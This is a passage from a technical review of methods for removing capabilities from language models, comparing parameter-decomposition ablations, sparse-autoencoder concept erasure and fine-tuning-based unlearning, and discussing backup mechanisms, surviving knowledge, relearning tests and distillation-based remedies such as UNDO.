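The main ablation used a 12-block model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents and deleted each in turn to see which completion it affected. Some affected only the numpy completion, some only the pandas completion, and others both. Several of those that affected both were also used often on general text, such as ones that respond at the start of every line. When they deleted the subcomponents specific to one completion, the KL divergence on general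 text stayed below 0.01. A shift in the probabilities of two tokens from 50:50 to 43:57 would give a divergence of about 0.01.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's only baseline was the decomposition trained without general text, which is a weak baseline because it had such heavy side effects. They did not compare the ablation with fine-tuning or run a relearning test. A LoRA adapter trained to forget the two completions, with general text as its retain set, might have been just as precise.

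A second edit gives better evidence that the subcomponents reflect the model's own mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the writing directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. On most tokens of general text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1. The subcomponents had not been trained for this swap, but Vigouroux and Sharkey tried no other pairs.

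### Trying to isolate a programming language

The np and pd completions are two memorised associations. Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted something closer to a whole skill: CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They took CSS code from the Pile, removed the comments to avoid picking up English, and decomposed the 67-million-parameter model with the remaining code as the target. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

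A model made only of these 1,638 subcomponents still handled CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model. On every other language tested, the divergence was 2 or more, and on English the model often just predicted "the". The subcomponents therefore seem to include most of what the model needs for CSS.

Many of them also serve other text, so deleting them all would not have removed CSS precisely. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore shortlisted subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One helps predict units such as "px" or "%" after a number. Another responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, which suggests that it depends on the surrounding language as well as on the spaces. When they deleted such subcomponents one at a time, predictions on CSS got worse and predictions on other languages hardly changed.

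These deletions removed particular CSS patterns and left the model with the rest of the language. Removing CSS entirely would also require deleting, or at least changing, the shared subcomponents. Parameter decomposition makes finer cuts than neuron pruning, but here it had the same problem: much of what a skill depends on also serves other skills. A preliminary check also suggested that some redundant CSS machinery had stayed in the remainder, which deleting subcomponents doesn't affect.

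### Removing German with one number

The closest comparison with gradient-based unlearning comes from an exploratory experiment that one of VPD's developers ran for a hackathon in 2026. The developer tried to remove German from the 67-million-parameter model while keeping English, and trained every edit to raise the loss on German to chance level, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on English text. Chance level is about 10.8, the loss of a model that gives all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability.

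The edit based on the decomposition could change only the masks of chosen subcomponents. The first attempt trained 16 masks, for the subcomponents ranked most relevant to German. It beat LoRA when there was very little German text to train on, but LoRA did better as the amount increased. The 16-mask edit also often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. Automatically written descriptions of the subcomponents suggested a reason, since 13 of the 16 concerned foreign text in general and only one mentioned German alone.

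The developer then trained only that mask. The table shows how much German text each edit needed to reach chance level on German while raising the English loss by less than 0.1 (about a 10% rise in perplexity).

| Edit | Numbers trained | German tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mask of one subcomponent | 1 | about 4 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on all 24 matrices | about 55,000 | 32 |
| Rank-4 LoRA on all 24 matrices | about 221,000 | 32 |

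The single mask also left French and Spanish almost untouched, but it damaged Italian. Judging by the texts that activate it, the subcomponent also responds to Italian, so its description was wrong. The LoRA adapters damaged all three languages, though rank 4 did less damage than rank 1. A LoRA adapter on only the matrix that contains the German subcomponent needed less German text than the larger adapters, but it still badly damaged the other languages. Much of the precision must therefore come from the subcomponent's own directions, not just from knowing which matrix to edit.

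The figure of four tokens excludes most of the German that the edit relied on. The decomposition had already used a large collection of text that included German, and the descriptions came from examples in such text. A developer who had to decompose the model first would need far more data and computation than LoRA requires. The approach would save resources only if one decomposition served many edits.

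The comparison of side effects also put LoRA at a disadvantage. Because of a setup mistake, the retain set contained only English, so nothing in the LoRA training discouraged harm to French, Spanish or Italian. Adding those languages to the retain set would probably have protected them. The result still has some practical value, because a developer can't list every ability worth keeping, and restricting the edit to one subcomponent limited the damage from an incomplete list. But that subcomponent was chosen after the first edit had failed, while LoRA was not retrained with a better retain set.

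In the best solution, training pushed the subcomponent's mask below zero, so that the subcomponent wrote the opposite of what it had written before. Deleting the subcomponent would instead mean setting its mask to 0. VPD's training only tests masks between 0 and 1, so it gives no assurance about the side effects of a negative one. A second solution, which made the subcomponent much stronger, also brought German close to chance level but harmed English more.

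Chance level is a questionable target, because a model that had never seen German would still predict some of the punctuation, numbers and names in a German text. Judged against a model retrained without German, the edit therefore removed too much. The edit may also be easy to undo, because it changed only the subcomponent's strength and sign and left its reading and writing directions in the weights. The experiment didn't include a relearning test.

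### Removing concepts from larger models

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their method, PISCES, takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature f has a direction w_f. Other researchers had already trained such autoencoders for both models, so the team did not have to decompose the weights from scratch.

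The output of a feed-forward layer is Σ a_i v_i, where a_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is the vector of its outgoing weights. Because the output is a weighted sum of these vectors, Gur-Arieh and colleagues take an autoencoder trained on the layer's outputs and apply it directly to each v_i. This gives the amount m_f of each feature f in a neuron's outgoing weights.

To find the features for a concept such as Harry Potter, they calculate which tokens each feature direction makes more or less likely. They keep the features whose strongest tokens are mostly about the concept, then check the selection by hand. If m̂_f is the largest amount of feature f in any neuron, the edit changes only the neurons in which m_f is at least a chosen fraction of m̂_f. In those neurons, it replaces m_f with −μ m̂_f, where μ sets the strength. Leaving aside the autoencoder's errors, the new outgoing weights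 are

v_i − (m_f + μ m̂_f) w_f.

Suppose a neuron contains 4 units of a feature, the maximum in any neuron is 5, and μ is 1. The edit changes the 4 to −5, so the neuron counteracts the concept whenever it is active. Like the German edit, this goes further than deletion, which would change the 4 to 0.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts, one at a time, from Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with two fine-tuning methods, RMU and ELM. ELM trains LoRA adapters to change the model's output probabilities. They also compared it with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which calculate weight changes that overwrite particular facts. For each concept, they tried 100 settings per method and used separate questions to choose the best one.

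The table gives scores as percentages of the original model's. For the concept scores, another language model graded answers to 50 open questions about each concept. The related subjects were similar to the removed concept, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. The last column shows accuracy on the removed concept after further training on text about it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues filtered this text to remove any passage containing an answer to the test questions.

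| Model and method | Removed concept | Related subjects | MMLU | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma: AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma: ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma: RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma: PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama: MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama: AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
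| Llama: ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama: RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama: PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Gemma, PISCES removed slightly more than ELM and did much less harm to related subjects. Its advantage over RMU was smaller, and the 95% confidence intervals for related subjects overlap. On Llama, PISCES and RMU were about equal before retraining. Editing feature directions was therefore clearly more precise than fine-tuning with ELM, but the evidence that it is more precise than RMU is weak.

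The difference after retraining was larger. On Llama, the RMU models returned to 93% of their original accuracy, while the PISCES models rose from 7.7% to 65.4%. The PISCES models still recovered more than 60% of the accuracy that the edit had removed. The retraining text left out the answers, so much of the recovered knowledge had probably stayed in the weights. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining about as well as PISCES, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by more than 40%. A low score after retraining can partly reflect general damage, so it is important to read the columns together.

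The retraining test may have favoured PISCES. RMU and ELM used the Wikipedia article on each concept as their forget set, and the retraining text came from the same material. Retraining may therefore have reversed their unlearning training quite directly, whereas PISCES had not trained on the article. A larger and more varied forget set might have made the fine-tuning methods harder to undo.

PISCES also depends on whether the autoencoder has a clean feature for the concept. It worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and worse for uranium, which had no precise features. Across the 11 concepts on Gemma, accuracy on the removed concept tended to be lower when the selected features matched it well (a correlation of −0.72). Removing concepts that needed more features tended to lower the model's MMLU score more (−0.64). Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this is because the autoencoder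 introduces a small error each time it rebuilds a neuron's weights. If so, coding would be hard to remove without lowering the model's other abilities, because it probably involves many features in many layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that removing one concept from Gemma with PISCES takes about a fifth of the computation of RMU or ELM. Removing ten takes about a fiftieth, because PISCES can reuse its search through the features. These estimates exclude training the autoencoder, which they say would significantly increase the total computation.

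### How far "surgical" is earned

Vigouroux and Sharkey describe their np and pd ablations as "surgical". This could mean that a developer can predict what an edit will do, or that the edit does less harm than fine-tuning.

There is some evidence that the effects of these edits can be predicted. The swapped completions came out as expected, and the descriptions of the German and foreign-language subcomponents explained most of the side effects on other languages. But the damage to Italian shows that a description can be wrong in a way that matters, so a developer would need to test the edited model on a broad range of text, as with any other method.

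The evidence that ablating components does less harm than fine-tuning is weaker. LoRA beat the emoticon edit when it had enough examples, and in the German test, LoRA's retain set left out the languages it damaged. The np, pd and CSS ablations were not compared with fine-tuning. PISCES was compared with stronger baselines, but its precision on Llama was no better than RMU's.

The models used for parameter decomposition are also very small. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned models about a hundred times as large as the 67-million-parameter model that VPD decomposed. That model could barely write coherent text in any language, so losing German only means a higher loss on German text. It isn't clear whether a more capable model's skills would separate more or less cleanly. A convincing test would remove a skill that the model can use, give the fine-tuning baseline a retain set that covers the neighbouring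 skills, and then retrain both edited models.

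## Backup mechanisms and knowledge the deletion misses

An edited model can keep a capability even without further training. It may have a second mechanism for the same task, so deleting one changes little. It may also store the knowledge in several forms, so an edit could stop it from writing in a language but not from understanding that language.

### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing that layer's output with its outputs on other prompts.

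Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, and the last step turns the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. McGrath and colleagues measured how much a layer's own output added to the logit of the model's highest-scoring token, then how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer had contributed. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because later layers might depend on the missing output.

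When researchers ablated attention layer 18, later layers changed their outputs. Attention layer 20 added substantially more to the logit of the preferred token than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers normally lower that logit, and they lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped raising it.

Around the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer that had added 1 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3. The size of a layer's contribution best predicted the amount of compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from the feed-forward layers.

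The two responses have different consequences for capability removal. If another attention layer can do the same task, the developer has to delete that layer's version as well. A feed-forward layer that lowers a logit less than before does not necessarily contain a second copy of the capability.

This model developed backups even though Google DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing them. Backups must therefore have at least one other cause.

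*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation after ablating single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of this compensation is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so dividing by its size amplifies what is left. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Setting a head's output to zero, as a deletion does, can change the size of the total more than replacing it with the head's output on other text.

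Rushing and Nanda also found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation, but which neurons did so varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A developer therefore couldn't prevent this compensation by deleting a short, fixed list of neurons.

### Finding backups before they matter

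GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, contains a well-studied set of backups. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, three attention heads help the model supply "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the gap between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight along with the first three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

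Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore ablate every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This method scored 0.941 at ranking the eight known backups above other heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

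The rescoring that Pochinkov and Schoots did after each round of pruning would reveal a backup only if the neuron's activity changed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something is missing. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and weight directions contributed to the correct answer. For 68 of them, the contribution depended reliably on the signal and roughly followed a straight line,

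contribution = b + γλ,

where b and γ are constants. In 52 cases γ was negative, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights.

Suppose a neuron adds b = 0.3 to the correct answer's score when a signal is absent, and the signal changes that contribution by γ = −0.4. In the intact model, where the signal is present, the neuron lowers the score by 0.1. Once the signal is removed, the neuron raises the score by 0.3, although it still follows the same rule. A developer who examined only the intact model would conclude that the neuron works against the capability and would leave it in place.

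Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten of the heads in GPT-2 Small's name circuit. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. Their account differs from Gong and colleagues' on what a backup does before a deletion, but both imply that a component can look useless in the intact model and still support the capability afterward. The size of γ tended to be larger when a neuron's incoming weights lined up with the output of the main neuron, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This alignment doesn't show whether γ is positive or negative, but a developer could use it to choose which neurons to test.

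Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output, even without any ablation. The reversal is stronger when that output is stronger. Deleting part of one layer would therefore probably weaken the next layer's reversal too, reducing the deletion's net effect.

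A later edit can also bring back something an earlier one removed. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes removing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, and then removing two unrelated concepts. Removing the fact raised its loss from 0.05 to 8.91, but the two later edits lowered it to 4.85. The corresponding probability fell from 95% to about 1 in 7,400, then rose to about 1 in 130. The effect did not appear clearly in all three models tested, but it suggests that developers should repeat their tests after every further edit.

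Most of these experiments ablated a few components to study a narrow behaviour, so they don't show how much of a broad skill such as coding would remain after a deletion. They do suggest an advantage for gradient-based unlearning. Its loss depends on the whole model's output, so if a backup starts to supply the answer, training keeps adjusting the weights to suppress it, whereas a one-off deletion removes only the components the developer selected.

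Training can also suppress the target knowledge without removing it from the network. *Erase or Hide?* describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to do this during unlearning.

### Copies hidden in the remainder

Parameter decomposition has particular trouble with duplicate mechanisms because its training rewards explaining the model with as few active subcomponents as possible. Suppose two mechanisms each add 10 to the logit of the right token, and the only competing token has a logit of zero. Either mechanism alone gives the right token a probability of about 99.995%, and both together raise it only slightly. Marking one of them as unimportant therefore reduces the importance penalty and barely affects the decomposition's accuracy.

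Adversarial masks don't solve this problem, because turning the unimportant mechanism up or down barely changes the prediction while the other mechanism is fully on. In the targeted version of the method, which decomposes only what the target text uses, the unimportant mechanism can end up in the remainder. A developer who deleted every subcomponent found for the target would then leave a working copy behind.

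Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a simple test for such copies. They delete a subcomponent from the full model and from a circuit made of only the active subcomponents. If a copy exists outside the circuit, the full model can still use it but the circuit can't. The test flags a subcomponent if deleting it raises the KL divergence from the original model by less than 0.1 in the full model but more than 0.2 in the circuit.

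To check the test, they built a toy model with a known duplicate. It had two attention layers and had to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training, they dropped each layer's contribution 40% of the time, always keeping at least one, so that each layer learned to copy the number on its own. The test flagged many of the attention subcomponents, which means the decomposition had missed their duplicates.

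The test found no sign of missing parts in the 12-block model that completes "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". It flagged some subcomponents in the CSS decomposition, though this evidence is preliminary.

The test applies only to subcomponents whose deletion does almost no harm in the full model but measurable harm in the bare circuit. Only a small fraction meet both conditions. The first condition is needed because a larger change in the full model's behaviour would make the comparison unfair. However, it also means the test could easily miss a backup that restored 70% of a lost logit, as in the Chinchilla model, because the remaining damage would be too large.

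The numpy result is weak evidence on its own because many of the deletions did more harm in the full model than in the bare circuit, so the test couldn't have revealed a backup. Deleting the relevant subcomponents from the full model did suppress both completions, which is more convincing because a complete backup would have prevented it. For CSS, a developer could decompose the edited model again to look for mechanisms that the first decomposition left in the remainder.

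### Writing a language and understanding it

A deletion can also fail because it blocks only one way of using the knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on producing, understanding and translating a language. Suppressing a single French feature from a sparse autoencoder stopped the model from producing French, but its comprehension of French and its MMLU performance stayed intact. The study concludes that such edits change what a model tends to write without changing its knowledge.

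The study acted on one feature, and French comprehension may depend on others. It leaves open whether editing neurons or further training would have the same limitation. Still, the result shows that measuring output can mislead. The German edit in the 67-million-parameter model raised the loss on German text to chance level, but this could happen whether the model stopped understanding German or only stopped predicting German words. Asking a question in German and requiring an answer in English would distinguish the two, but that model was too small for such a test.

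Comprehension and production may not always separate so cleanly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) argues that language models use a single entangled code for reading and writing. One of its experiments ablated attention heads and layers to test whether this impaired the two abilities differently, but the paper withdraws both statistics it calculated from the results, so the experiment offers little evidence against the French study.

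Like the German edit and PISCES, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) set features to negative values. A negative value can cancel contributions to the unwanted output from other parts of the network. This may make the edit more effective, but it leaves those parts in the model.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Suslik and colleagues measured how much erasure depends on the form of the question. They removed 18 concepts, one at a time, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and wrote every test question in multiple-choice and open versions. Besides RMU, they tested CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress autoencoder features linked to the concept, and SNMF, which finds features by factorising activations and removes them from the feed-forward weights.

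With four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy. The third column below corrects for this by assuming that a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer.

| Model and method | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: no edit | 73.3% | 64% | 52.3% |
| Gemma: RMU | 43.4% | 25% | 7.3% |
| Gemma: CRISP | 32.9% | 11% | 2.1% |
| Gemma: SNMF | 43.7% | 25% | 12.9% |
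| Llama: no edit | 84.4% | 79% | 67.1% |
| Llama: RMU | 22.8% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Llama: CRISP | 36.9% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Llama: SNMF | 43.8% | 25% | 10.7% |

Guessing explains much but not all of the gap between the two formats. After RMU, Gemma kept about 14% of its original accuracy on open questions and, after correcting for guessing, about 38% on multiple choice. Suslik and colleagues tuned the methods for multiple-choice questions, so tuning for open questions didn't cause the gap. However, RMU reduced Llama to chance on multiple choice, so erasure in one format can carry over to the other.

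The main comparison excludes PISCES because the method is designed to suppress open-ended output and did poorly on multiple-choice questions. The earlier PISCES results came from open-ended questions, so they may overstate how much knowledge it removed.

Some of the surviving knowledge seems to be in the token embeddings. Suslik and colleagues' method, EMBER, finds directions shared by the embeddings of related tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtracts those linked to the concept being removed. Used alone on Gemma, it lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 73.3% to 49.4%, compared with 62.2% for adding random noise to the same embeddings. Combining EMBER with RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 29.9%, close to chance, from 43.4% with RMU alone, but raised accuracy on open questions from 7.3% to 12.0%.

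Gemma's original design uses the same table to read tokens and to score them at the output, but EMBER edits only the copy used for reading. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights could copy the untouched output table over the edited one, which would restore the embeddings without any training.

EMBER also changes only English tokens, so a model might still recognise the concept in another language. According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), researchers have developed and tested almost all unlearning methods in a single language.

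### Checks to make before retraining

A developer who has deleted coding ability should first test whether the whole edited model can still write working programs. The tests should also include tasks that use the same knowledge but don't require writing code, such as choosing the correct program from four options, finding a bug or explaining a function in English. The developer should vary the wording and language of the requests, and compare the scores with chance and, if one exists, with a retrained reference model.

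The developer should then look for backups by ablating the remaining components again to see which have become more important to coding since the deletion. With parameter decomposition, this search has to include the remainder. Testing the activations can reveal knowledge that never reaches the output. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes one such test, which tries to restore the missing features inside the edited model without retraining it. If the model can code again once those features are restored, the deletion left the later steps of the skill in place.

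## Whether a removed capability returns after further training

An edited model may fail every test of a skill and still regain it after a short round of retraining. Relearning tests measure this recovery.

### How to read a relearning test

Whether a removed capability returns depends on the retraining text, the length of the retraining, the score used and the comparison model. It also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. An edit can look robust at one learning rate and fail at another. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) retrain for 500 steps on the forget set at several learning rates and report the rate that recovers the most.

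Suppose a model scored 60% on a programming test before the edit, 5% after it and 40% after retraining. It has regained 35 of the 55 points it lost, or about 64%. Whether that counts against the edit depends on how much the same retraining improves a reference model that had never seen code before. If the reference goes from 4% to 38%, the edited model had almost no head start. If the reference only reaches 10%, much of the skill had survived the edit.

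Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, measured how fast a network retrained without certain images learns them. They removed a subclass from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A subclass is a group of images within a class, so its label also belongs to images that stay. The retrained network labelled 28.67% of the removed images correctly before relearning and 95.10% after one epoch (a single pass over the data). An unlearned network that reached 95% in the same test might therefore have forgotten the subclass completely. One epoch is also too long to tell methods apart, because even a network that never saw the subclass is close to the maximum by then.

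The score before relearning also needs a reference. When the forget set was a collection of individual images from CIFAR-100, the retrained network classified 69.5% of them correctly, since it had learned from similar images. SalUn, which trains only the weights that matter most to the forget set, came close with 74.9%. Vahedifar and colleagues also used an audit to measure how well they could detect whether a network had been trained on each image. SalUn scored 89.45 on this audit, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect detection. Their own method, LwU, scored 55.1 on the audit but classified 95.6% of the forgotten images correctly. Someone who wants a record deleted would care more about the audit than about accuracy, and the reverse holds for someone who wants a skill removed.

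### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Retraining on the forget set teaches the model the same material it is then tested on. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the facts that a model should have forgotten into two groups, retrain on one group and test only on the other. They choose independent facts, such as different people's birthdays, so that knowing one group doesn't help with guessing the other. The model can't learn the tested facts from the retraining text, so if its accuracy on them rises well above chance, they must still have been in its weights.

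This design largely removes the need for a retrained reference, because a model that never knew the held-back facts would stay near chance on them. When Deeb and Roger tested existing unlearning methods this way on facts from the model's original training, retraining recovered 88% of the original accuracy.

The methods looked more robust when the model had learned the facts in an extra round of fine-tuning. Tests that implant facts and then remove them may therefore overestimate how well a method works. This concern applies to tests on the TOFU biographies, which Chen and colleagues used to compare selective pruning with gradient-based methods, and to tests on the facts that Yagnik and colleagues added through LoRA adapters.

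Suslik and colleagues retrain the model on text about the removed concept with the answers taken out, the same looser test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied to PISCES. The remaining text could still help a model rule out some wrong options, so a model that had never encountered Harry Potter would probably improve a little after reading about Hogwarts. Neither group measured the size of this effect.

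The design is harder to apply to a skill, because the parts of a skill aren't independent. A model that relearns loops in Python will probably get better at loops in Java, whether or not its knowledge of Java survived the edit. To test whether coding was removed, a researcher could retrain the model on Python and test it on Java, but would still need to do the same with a reference model that never saw code.

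### After deleting neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied how a deleted concept returns in DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and the larger GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model for three epochs to find and classify names in text, such as those of people and places. They then ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero, a much larger deletion than the 2% steps of selective pruning.

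DistilBERT's F1 score on all types of name fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning. The F1 score combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Two epochs of retraining brought the score back to 0.915, and after eight epochs it was 0.928.

The concept returned in a different place. Before pruning, the neurons most closely linked to place names were in the later layers, but after retraining, many were in earlier ones. Lo and colleagues compared the words that activated each neuron most strongly before pruning and after retraining. The neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to a similar one before, and afterwards they responded to a mixture of their original concept and the relearned one. Deleting these neurons in a second round of pruning would therefore also remove their original functions.

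This experiment shows that a concept can return after a large deletion, but it doesn't show how much of the concept survived the deletion. The retraining used the same labelled data as the original fine-tuning, and there was no reference model that had never learned the task. Retraining lasted two epochs, compared with three for the original fine-tuning, which is not clear evidence of a head start. DistilBERT had also learned about names from ordinary text before any fine-tuning, and the remaining half of the network may have kept some of that knowledge.

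A control experiment raises doubts about whether the pruning found the right neurons. When Lo and colleagues deleted the same number of neurons from DistilGPT2 at random, its F1 score fell from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than deleting the place-name neurons caused. The score also recovered more slowly, reaching 0.330 after two epochs and 0.453 after eight. Lo and colleagues take the faster recovery after deleting place-name neurons as a sign that the model adapts distinctively when it loses a concept. A simpler explanation is that this deletion did less damage, so there was less to repair.

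### After gradient-based unlearning

Lee and colleagues tested a case in which fine-tuning appeared to remove a capability perfectly, judging by the model's outputs. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, half in English and half in Korean, and a reference model on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. A developer couldn't use this method in practice, since it requires the reference model that unlearning is meant to replace.

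The two models now behaved almost identically, but when both were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the reference model learned it, at every learning rate tested. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the reference model. Like the bilingual model, this network matched the reference's outputs, but it learned Korean at about the reference's speed. The difference in learning speed must therefore have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

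Models quickly relearned Korean and the unwanted arithmetic after three practical unlearning methods had suppressed them to some extent. The methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget text.

Forgotten material can return even when further training includes none of it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to around 50%. Fine-tuning only on the retain set, the training data that was not meant to be forgotten, raised it back to nearly 100%. A network retrained without the forgotten images stayed at about 50%, so the classifiers can't simply have worked out the labels from similar pictures. Accuracy recovered this way after many unlearning methods. A company that removed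 a capability and then continued ordinary training could bring it back by accident.

Training on new material may be less likely to bring back a removed capability. Vahedifar and colleagues trained a classifier on three groups of image classes, deleted one class, and then trained it on two more groups. This table shows accuracy on the deleted class.

| Unlearning method | Right after deletion | After learning two more groups |
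|---|---|---|
| Selective synaptic dampening | 30.9% | 32.8% |
| SalUn | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| SCRUB | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| LwU | 0% | 0% |

None of the averages changed much, though they come from only three runs and varied widely for dampening and SCRUB. LwU resets the weights that matter mainly to the forget set. It also blocks the deleted class during its later training, which helps explain the zeros. But in a class-deletion test, LwU scored about 48 on the image-by-image audit both before and after the later training, so there was no sign that the deleted images were returning in a less visible form.

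The result was worse when the deleted data shared a label with data that stayed, so LwU couldn't block the label. In an experiment with recordings of people's hand movements and forces, the training that repaired the damage from deletion also moved accuracy on the deleted recordings back towards its original level. The repair normally uses the unedited model as a teacher, but the result was similar when Vahedifar and colleagues used a model fully retrained without the deleted recordings. Some of the recovery therefore came from the remaining data with the same label.

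### Distilling the edited model into a fresh network

If the old weights make relearning fast, a developer can train a new network without them. Lee and colleagues first unlearn the capability in the usual way, then use distillation, which means training a new network, with random starting weights, to copy the edited model's outputs. The new network learns what the edited model still does, but has no direct access to anything in the edited model's weights that doesn't show in those outputs.

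The distilled models resisted 500 steps of relearning much better than the models that had only undergone unlearning. In some cases, they relearned Korean or the unwanted arithmetic almost as slowly as the reference model trained on filtered data. This held for all three unlearning methods, although RMU did less well on arithmetic. After RMU, the model still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% after MaxEnt. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when unlearning has separated the two abilities poorly. An unlearned model that still shows some of the unwanted skill can pass it on to the distilled model.

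Distillation requires far less labelling than filtering the original data. The unlearning step used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the training text, and the distillation step can use unlabelled text. But training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the edited model's weights without erasing them completely, then repairs the model by distillation. If θ stands for the edited weights and N for random weights of the kind used to start training, the damaged weights are

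θ′ = (1 − α) θ + αβN.

The constant α sets the amount of damage and β sets the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains random noise at 6% of the usual starting scale. When both constants are 1, nothing of the old model remains and UNDO becomes full distillation.

Damaging the model more makes it more resistant to relearning but requires more repair. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required. The extra computation would be much smaller for a developer who already planned to distil a large model into a cheaper one, since they would only need to add an unlearning step before distillation.

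Lee and colleagues also report that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, but their most detailed comparisons come from small models and skills that are easy to tell apart. Korean made up half of the language model's training text and shares little vocabulary with English. Coding would be harder to separate from other skills, because the new network could learn things that are also useful for programming from the edited model's explanations and step-by-step reasoning in English.

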